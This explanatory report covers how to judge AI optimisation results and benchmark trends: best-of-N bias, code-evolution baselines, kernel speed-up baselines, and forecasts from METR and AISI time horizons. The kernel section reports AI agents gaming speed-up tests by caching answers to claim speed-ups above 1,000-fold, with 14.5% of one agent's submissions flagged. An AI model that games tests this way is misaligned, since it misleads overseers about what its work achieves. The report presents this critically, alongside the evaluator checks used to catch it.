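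## Judging an optimisation claim: what a best-found solution shows

An optimisation task, such as packing circles into a square or making a program run faster, has no pass mark, unlike an exploit, which either works or doesn't. The model and its scaffold produce many candidate solutions, a computer scores each one, and the published result is the best. That result depends on how long the search ran and what kinds of solution it could consider, as well as on the model.

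### Why more tries give a better result

Suppose each try gets a score from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently of the others. The best of N tries is below x only if all N are, so

P(best < x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ)^N

where Φ(z) is the chance that a single try scores less than z standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is μ + mσ, and m depends only on N:

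| Number of tries (N) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean (m) | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Suppose method A averages 100 points and method B averages 108, both with a standard deviation of 10. A's expected best score is about 125 after 100 tries, and B's is about 123 after 10. Someone who saw only these best scores would choose A, although a typical try with B scores higher.

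Unlike this model, many real tasks have a ceiling. Once a search has found the best possible packing, further tries can't improve the result, so a good method and a mediocre one can end up with the same record.

If a computer can check a solution exactly, the number of tries it took to find doesn't weaken the claim that the solution exists. For example, a packing that passes the check is valid even if it took a million tries to find. The number of tries matters when someone uses the solution as evidence that a model or method is good at finding such solutions.

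### How code evolution works

Many of the best-known AI optimisation results come from code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a computer scores them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made the approach famous in 2025. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) credits it with improving a 56-year-old bound on matrix multiplication and designing scheduling rules for Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve is closed-source, so researchers often compare their methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI.

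One standard test is to pack 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A code evolution system works on it like this:

1. A person writes an evaluator, which checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii, and usually supplies a simple starting program.
2. The system picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few others as inspiration.
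3. It puts them into a prompt and asks a language model to improve the parent.
4. It runs the new program and scores the packing that comes out.
5. It adds the program and its score to the archive and returns to step 2, often hundreds of times.

Much of the complexity is meant to stop the programs from becoming too similar. AlphaEvolve divides its archive into "islands" that evolve separately, and keeps the best program of each of several types. ShinkaEvolve rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and adjusts which of several language models it uses during the search.

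### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether the machinery of code evolution helps by comparing it with two baselines. The first, random sampling, sends the same prompt to a language model up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, starts with 20 programs. The prompt for each program in the next generation includes three programs, with their scores, chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors. After ten generations, it starts again from scratch. Neither baseline favours parents with good scores.

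They took nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's original paper and gave each method $20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are the results on five of the problems:

| Problem | Better is | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
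| Circle packing | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

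Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems (four wins and two ties) and lost on three. Random sampling matched or beat it on four (two wins and two ties) and lost on five. These results are good evidence that ShinkaEvolve had no large advantage at this budget, but they don't show that the baselines are better.

Each ShinkaEvolve result comes from a single run, because running all three methods cost over $70 per problem, and another run might have ended differently. In a separate test on circle packing with a plain prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in only one of three runs. ShinkaEvolve also sometimes used cheaper Gemini 2.5 models, while the baselines always used Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Gideoni and colleagues adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, and one of them works at the company that built it.

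The comparison with AlphaEvolve is much weaker. Sequential sampling matched or beat it on four of the nine problems, but nobody outside Google knows AlphaEvolve's budget, which was probably far above $20, and it probably had more expert knowledge. AlphaEvolve improved on the earlier record for all nine. By the published figures, ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each did so on four, and random sampling on two. The problems come from AlphaEvolve's own paper, so the selection favours it. Still, no method came close, for $20, to the human record for the kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one.

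The table also shows that ShinkaEvolve's circle packing beats AlphaEvolve's by only 0.00012, or about 0.005%. An improvement this small can matter in mathematics, where any improvement counts as a new record, but it is almost no evidence of which system searches better.

The baselines also did well on other kinds of task. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems that call for good approximate solutions, with each method generating 50 programs. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six, but random sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two. Sequential sampling builds on earlier programs, which seems to help when a solution needs many rounds of improvement.

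All these tests used models from 2025, so they can't rule out that newer models benefit more from a sophisticated search. A fair test of that would vary only the search method. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), for example, compares a new search method with an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, giving both the same model, task description, starting program, evaluator and time limit.

### Hints and the way a person poses the problem

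The prompt can contain part of the solution. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing states the best known result, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a software package for adjusting the radii. With these hints, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs, compared with one of three without them. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would succeed one time in five.

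The same hints seemed to harm the baselines. Random sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to prevent the mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make, while other methods make different ones. So giving every method the same prompt is not always fair, especially if one method's developers wrote it.

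How people formulated the problem mattered more than the search did. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mix of waves. The task is to build a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's team used mathematicians' earlier formulation, which builds the function from four standard polynomials. Searching within it lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and none of the methods got below that. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound roughly 20 times as much as the search had.

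They also shrank the search space by capping each circle's radius at 0.1. All three methods then reached the same packing score of 2.514, well below the usual 2.636.

### Who deserves the credit

A record of this kind depends on the model, the search method and how people formulated the problem. For the uncertainty inequality, the result changed a lot with the formulation but not with the search method, so most of the credit for 0.3482 belongs to the people who reformulated the problem. Gideoni and colleagues didn't compare weak and strong models, so their results can't show how much the model contributed.

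The evaluator is also part of the set-up. It can return only a score, or it can add details, such as error messages and timings, that help the model see what went wrong. In tests on three kinds of task, Agrawal and colleagues found that such details made the search reach good results four to six times faster and improved the final scores. A person may also step in during a run. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), where agents write fast code for graphics processors, people never edited the code, but when progress stalled they pushed the agents towards bolder strategies or gave them references the agents had failed to find.

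A problem's formulation can mislead forecasters by setting a limit that no better model can pass. If evaluators had kept the old version of the uncertainty inequality, successively stronger models would all have scored 0.3521, and progress would have seemed to stop. A sudden improvement can be equally misleading if it comes from a person who rewrote the problem, because that person's insight may not help with the next problem, whereas a better model probably would. Models may increasingly reformulate problems themselves, but showing this requires a run in which nobody did it for them.

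### When the score is noisy

The sum of the radii in a packing can be calculated exactly, so the program with the best score is the best one found. Many other scores depend partly on luck, so keeping the highest score from a search introduces the same upward bias as reporting a model's best score from several scaffolds.

Gideoni and colleagues tested automated methods of designing scaffolds that the small model GPT-4.1 nano would use to answer competition mathematics questions. Each method tried dozens of scaffolds on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American competition, running each question three times, and kept the scaffold with the highest accuracy. On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for every automated method. A simple hand-made scaffold, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points and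 scored higher than all of them.

The best-of-N formula explains the size of the drop fairly well. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing an accuracy's standard deviation to 0.5 points takes over 60 repetitions per question. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 × √(60/3), or 2.2 points. The expected best of 50 tries is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so if 50 scaffolds were equally good, the winner's score would be about 5 points too high. Harder questions in 2025 would account for the other 5 points, as they probably did for the hand-made scaffold. This calculation is rough because some scaffolds are noisier than others.

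When Gideoni and colleagues ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the original 2024 questions, the accuracies were lower than the search had reported. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one found by random sampling in only 49% of comparisons between single runs, although the two had seemed to differ.

The remedy is to measure promising candidates again. Gideoni and colleagues first test every scaffold with few repetitions, then rerun the best 20% with more and choose among those. They estimate that this uses half the budget needed to measure every scaffold thoroughly. Random sampling with this procedure found a scaffold that beat all the earlier automated ones and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

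The final score should come from questions that were not used to choose the scaffold, as in *Harness-Bench*. On each of four benchmarks, *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) uses 300 questions for the search and the final selection, and keeps about 300 others only for testing the winner. If the same questions were used to choose a "best scaffold" and to score it, readers should assume that the score is too high.

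### Faster than what?

Speed-up benchmarks ask an agent to make code run faster without changing what it does. Many of them use kernels, which are small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). The result is a ratio:

speed-up = time of the baseline / time of the new code

The choice of baseline can change the reported improvement as much as the agent's work does. In an invented example, a new kernel takes 2 milliseconds. It is 5 times as fast as a general-purpose library that takes 10 milliseconds, but only 1.25 times as fast as the best code that companies already use, which takes 2.5 milliseconds.

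KernelBench, a widely used test, compares kernels with the basic mode of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. Agrawal and colleagues report that 87% of their AI-generated kernels matched or beat PyTorch on this test, so the figure includes kernels that were no faster. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) object in *SOL-ExecBench* that many of KernelBench's problems come from outdated AI models, and that code can beat PyTorch without using the newest hardware features.

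A benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA compares a kernel's run time with the calculated shortest time that the hardware could allow. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a set baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. NVIDIA's own agent had a median score of 0.732 over 235 problems. The limit stays the same when software improves, so scores from different years are easier to compare. However, it applies to only one GPU, the B200. Perhaps no real kernel can reach it, so a score below 1 doesn't prove that there is room for improvement.

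A faster kernel may also hardly speed up the program that uses it. If a kernel takes up a share f of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times faster. With f = 20% and k = 6.6, that is only 1.2.

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared kernels written by five agents with the kernels that companies use in practice, first in isolation and then inside complete AI models. Speed-ups were 1.6 to 6.6 times for single kernels but at most 1.25 times for whole models, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels worked correctly without changes. Some kernels failed only in combination. Of the agents' fastest versions of whole model layers, 37% broke when they had to use the agents' own versions of smaller parts.

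Moving from isolated tasks to complete models also changed the ranking. Claude Code did at least as well as another agent, KDA, on every type of isolated task, but KDA scored three times as high on complete models. That score multiplies speed by correctness and by the share of models that run properly, so the gap doesn't mean KDA's models were three times as fast.

Some large reported speed-ups aren't real. In early runs described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, agents reported speed-ups of more than 1,000-fold because their kernels stored the answer the first time and returned it afterwards. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions for gaming the test. Their evaluator fixes the GPU's clock speed, clears its cache and runs each submission in a separate process. An extreme speed-up measured without such checks is more likely to be an error than a real improvement.

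### Time limits and human records

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows how much a result can depend on when the search stops. The nanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In this version, agents try to improve the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training. Lower scores are better, with a starting score of 3,290 and a human record of 2,600. An agent has therefore closed (3,290 − score)/690 of the gap between the two.

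Prime Intellect ran 18 models 153 times in total and compares the best run of each. None of the models is as new as GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the share of the gap that six of them had closed after 24 hours and by the end of the run:

| Model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 28% | 34% | 3.4 |
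| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |

After a day, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 and far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but both later overtook it in runs of about the same length. Claude Fable 5 led both after a day and at the end, but its final lead is exaggerated because its run lasted two to four times as long as the others. Fable 5 closed as much of the gap in the first day as in the following week.

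These are also best-of-N results, because Prime Intellect picks each model's best run. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap in one scaffold and 46% in another, a difference that could be due to the scaffold or to luck.

The human record is the best of many people's attempts and can change, so it isn't a fixed measure of human ability either. If someone lowered it to 2,500, Claude Fable 5's share would fall from 82% to 71% without any change in the model.

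A comparison with individual people avoids that problem but needs its own time limit. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. To forecast from this result, readers need to know how long the people worked and how many attempts the models had. Such tasks can also have a large effect on METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped when a handful of them were left out. These tasks suit AI agents well because an agent can test far more ideas than a person in the same time and gets a score for each.

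Another way to compare models is to fix the result and measure the time it takes to reach it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get the program as fast as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as quick. That figure is easier to use than a ratio of running times, because it doesn't require knowing how hard the last few per cent of speed are to gain. But it comes from a single task, and since everyone had an AI model, it can't show how much faster they were than people working without one.

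## Fit a trend and extrapolate it

A forecast needs scores for several generations of models and a curve through them. Producing one takes five steps:

1. Choose scores obtained under the same protocol, or correct for the differences.
2. Put them on a scale that doesn't run out at 100%, such as the time horizon.
3. Fit a curve to the scores and the models' release dates.
4. Extend the curve to the date of interest.
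5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable protocols, and report the range of results.

For time horizons, the usual curve is an exponential. The analyst takes the models that were the best available when they came out, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and draws a straight line through the points. The doubling time D is how long the line takes to rise by a factor of two. If the horizon is H₀ today, the forecast for t days from now is

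H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

If H₀ is twice as high as it should be, the forecast is also doubled at every date, and the trend reaches any threshold one doubling time later than predicted. An error in D distorts the forecast more at later dates, because D is in the exponent.

METR chose the exponential after comparing it with a straight line and a hyperbola on models from 2019 to March 2025, where it fitted much better than either. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which levels off, but rejected it because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. A forecaster therefore can't determine from the data when the growth will end, and an exponential forecast assumes that it won't end before the target date.

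### How new tasks changed METR's trend

In January 2026, METR revised the task set it uses to estimate time horizons. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or estimated human time of 53 others. This raised the total from 170 to 228 and left only 102 of the original tasks unchanged. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131.

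The 34-day difference in doubling time has a large effect over two years, which is 4.4 doublings at the old rate and 5.6 at the new one. The horizon would grow about 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in both versions, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 on the new ones. Two years after its release, the forecast horizon would be 103 hours (about two and a half 40-hour work weeks) with the old version and 255 hours (more than six weeks) with the new one.

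The trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell while the newer models' rose. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones.

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to AISI's open-source Inspect. It attributes the changes in the horizons mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a "relatively small share" to the software, but doesn't quantify their shares. To check the software's effect, it ran three models on the new tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. These results support METR's view, but none of the three models was recent. METR also compared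 newer models on the old tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect.

The two trends also use different models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. The old trend was fitted to 17 models that were the best of their time and the new one to 11, so some of the 34-day difference may come from the missing models.

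METR gives 95% confidence intervals of 129 to 211 days for the old doubling time and 107 to 161 days for the new one. Over two years, these imply growth of 11- to 51-fold and 23- to 113-fold. The overlap between the ranges doesn't mean the difference is due to chance, because the intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

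The starting year changes the forecast even more than the task set does:

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time (days) | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 170 tasks | 196 | 13-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 170 tasks | 165 | 21-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 228 tasks | 131 | 48-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 170 tasks | 109 | 104-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 228 tasks | 89 | 302-fold |

Someone who believes that reasoning models permanently sped up progress would start the fit in 2024. That shorter period contains fewer models, though, so a single strong one near the end can change the slope a lot. METR gives no confidence intervals for the trends since 2024.

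Each doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range in 2023 and the best models had passed the top of it by early 2025, so part of the growth since 2023 was unusually easy. Doublings since early 2025 took more improvement, so keeping the same doubling time would mean faster progress in the underlying ability.

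Errors in the analysis can also change the slope of the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had lowered the estimated horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. The horizon had doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the January trends were probably about 5% too steep. Changing the tasks has a much larger effect.

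Uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but this hardly affects D, because raising every model's horizon by a similar percentage does not change the slope. The slope would change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks. This possible bias is still untested.

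### The same trend at two budgets

AISI's cyber time horizons show how much a trend can depend on the budget. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% success was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate implies 2.8-fold growth in a year, and the second implies 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

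The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. But it does depend on the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI found that with a limit of 50 million tokens, the trend for the past year's models is about 60% steeper and the frontier horizon is about 14 hours instead of 2.

AISI has published no doubling time for the 50-million-token budget, so any projection at that budget is illustrative. Suppose the horizon at 2.5 million tokens keeps doubling every 4.7 months, and the slope at 50 million is 60% steeper. The doubling time at 50 million is then 4.7/1.6, or about 2.9 months.

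| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon now | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Growth over one year | 5.9-fold | 17-fold |
| 80% horizon in a year | 12 hours | 240 hours |

The gap between results at the two budgets grows from 7-fold to 20-fold in a year. Someone who multiplied the low-budget forecast by today's factor of seven to allow for more tokens would get 82 hours instead of 240.

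But 240 hours is not a sensible forecast. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so even the 14-hour figure extrapolates beyond the tasks. Longer tasks also need more tokens, so a fixed limit of 50 million will eventually limit the horizon as 2.5 million does now, unless models keep needing fewer tokens for the same work.

AISI keeps the low limit in its regular series both to keep results comparable over time and to keep horizons measurable. To find the task length at which success drops to 80%, evaluators need tasks that the model sometimes fails. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate horizons. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

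A low token limit is a reasonable way to keep a saturated test in use, as long as readers treat the result as performance within 2.5 million tokens. A ministry that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do in a year needs the curve at a high token budget, which also requires longer tasks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

Time horizons need human times for every task, which most benchmarks don't have. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses ordinary scores instead. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so that a trend can continue after any single benchmark becomes saturated. Every model gets a capability C, and every benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

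score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if a third model has scores on both of their benchmarks. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark each have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A middle model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. If a new model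 scores 73% on the hard benchmark, it is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 30 points above the old model.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The estimates don't use release dates, so fitting a trend is a separate step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, uses the scale to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations. The Cyber-ECI applies the same idea to cyber tests.

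The links hold only under certain assumptions, one of which is that a single number can describe a model's ability on all 41 benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces that number with four separate abilities, because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI. If a model improved only at coding, its score on the one-number index would still rise, and a forecaster might wrongly expect it to have improved at everything.

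Each benchmark must also be equally hard for equally capable models, whatever year they came out. Contamination breaks this assumption. If newer models have seen a benchmark's answers, the test is easier for them than for the older models whose scores set its difficulty, so the index overstates the newer models' capability.

Finally, the method needs scores that aren't too close to 0% or 100%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A very strong model tested mainly on old benchmarks might not qualify until someone runs it on harder ones, so the trend can have the least data for the most recent models.

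### The same ranking with a different trend

The choice of benchmarks can change a trend without changing how models rank. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price per token fell between January 2025 and July 2026 at a given level of capability. Zhu measured capability on a scale much like the ECI, which he built from 4,605 scores. Ten older benchmarks, which he calls anchors, link the early models to the recent ones.

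Zhu also checked whether models of equal overall capability did equally well on each anchor, whatever year they came from. Six of the nine anchors he could test failed this check. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

When Zhu removed the six suspect anchors and rebuilt the scale, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The estimated yearly fall in prices changed much more. The table gives this fall in natural logarithms, so a fall of 0.51 multiplies the price by e^(−0.51), or about 0.60, each year. Each row uses a different method of handling the errors in the capability estimates.

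| How Zhu handled errors in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method chosen in advance | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Correction for the errors | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

If we treat the estimates as exact, something that costs a dollar now would cost 17 cents in two years on the full scale and 47 cents on the reduced one. The ranking alone doesn't show this difference, because a trend depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

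In Zhu's data, the average model on sale improved by about the same amount on both scales, but the price difference associated with each unit of capability roughly halved when he removed the anchors. The same improvement was then worth less money, so the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices was smaller.

The evidence is weaker under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, where the difference could be zero. He explains that this method underestimates how strongly prices depend on capability, which hides part of the effect. The list of suspect anchors came from his own audit, so the exercise can't prove that they were contaminated. But two of the three methods clearly show that removing a few doubtful benchmarks can halve a trend without changing the leaderboard, which is all a forecaster needs to know.

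The prices also moved unevenly. Two of the 18 months account for half of the change in Zhu's pre-planned index, because cheap, capable models entered the market in those months. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Starting the period one month later lowers the yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu concludes that a rate fitted to so short a period can't support a forecast of later months, and the same warning applies to short capability trends.

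Claims of acceleration depend even more than trends do on the distances between models' scores, because they compare progress in one period with progress in another. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own capabilities index. If that index placed the newest models a little too far apart, some of the acceleration would be an artefact, even if the index ranked every model correctly.

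The forecast also depends on what caused the acceleration. If AI is doing more of the research, progress could keep speeding up, whereas a one-off change in training would give a jump and then a return to the old pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check.

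### METR's November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, the best models were solving most of METR's long tasks, so METR built harder ones. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons kept doubling at that pace for two years, they would grow about 100-fold.

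Joining this figure to the earlier ones would be a mistake. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the previous task set. A rise from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would mean a doubling time of almost eight months, more than twice what METR reports. Even starting from the 7 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 had without the public tasks, the doubling time would be a little under five months, still longer than METR's. The most likely explanation is that a given model has a shorter horizon on the harder tasks, so figures from the two task sets aren't on the same scale.

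The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

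A forecaster can't use these results to estimate how fast models are improving at such work, because there is no slope to measure if every model produces no useful evaluations. The next generation might also produce none, or it might suddenly produce useful ones, just as scores rose suddenly on many benchmarks where they had been close to zero. Researchers would see progress before the first success if they used a graded scale to rate how close each design comes to being useful.

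Progress could plausibly be slower, though, because training on automatically checked answers, which has driven gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. For example, it may take a year to find out whether a researcher's new direction was a good choice.

### Where the extrapolation loses its support

The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR's January task set has no task longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. When estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest also tend to have overestimated lengths, and correcting for this could cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. A forecast of a 250-hour horizon assumes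 that success rates keep falling with task length in the same way on tasks eight times as long as any in the set.

Extrapolation is also limited by subject. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons in the domains it has examined outside its own task set. A forecaster with a few measurements from a new domain can reasonably use METR's doubling time as a first guess, but has to measure the starting level in that domain. Without any measurements there, even the doubling time is speculation.

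Even within computing, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but none on WeirdML, where models work without external tools. Developers haven't focused recent training on that way of working, which may explain the difference. Epoch AI adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The last limit is that benchmark tasks differ from jobs. Naam, whose comparison put benchmark-based horizons far above those for companies' internal work, also finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. These data cover only four months at one company, and employees may have given the models messier work as the models improved, which would hold the internal horizon down. If the pattern continues, no fixed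 discount will turn a benchmark forecast into a workplace forecast, because the two will have different slopes.

### Why the trends still deserve weight

Despite these problems, separate measurements show fast growth. AISI applied its own method to METR's software results and found that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months for its own cyber tasks. The two organisations use different tasks, scaffolds and human times, but they test much the same models on work that computers can check, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Even so, a quirk of one task set would not easily explain such similar growth rates.

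Forecasts based on these trends have also been too low more often than too high. In early 2025, METR's published doubling time was about seven months, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The trend implied a horizon of roughly 3.6 hours a year later. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or 7 without the public tasks. The forecast was too low by a factor of two to three, and the steeper trends since 2023 or 2024 would have come closer.

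People who knew the data well made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster at METR writes that their prediction for all of 2026 looked too low within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. The forecaster no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. In November the best horizon was 27 hours, so this was right, though narrowly and on harder tasks than the forecaster had in mind.

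The earlier forecasts were too low, but the next one may not be. Each assumed a constant doubling time while the actual doubling time was getting shorter, and it could lengthen again if computing power or suitable training data became scarce. Their record is still a good reason not to treat the slowest trend as the cautious choice, especially for someone preparing for cyber attacks, where the dangerous error is to expect them too late.

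### Carrying the uncertainty into the forecast

The last step is to give a range that covers differences in protocol as well as chance. The central forecast starts at 27 hours and uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The range uses doubling times of 89 and 165 days, the fastest and slowest of METR's estimates since 2023. Both come from the older task sets, so the range is only a rough guide to how far protocol choices could move the result.

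| | 165 days | 3.6 months | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in one year | 125 hours | 270 hours | 470 hours |
| Horizon in two years | 580 hours | 2,700 hours | 8,200 hours |

After one year, the highest forecast is almost four times the lowest. After two years, it is 14 times the lowest, and the forecasts range from about a third of a working year to four working years. The starting level is uncertain too. If it could be wrong by a factor of two either way, as METR often finds, the range after one year widens to 60–940 hours.

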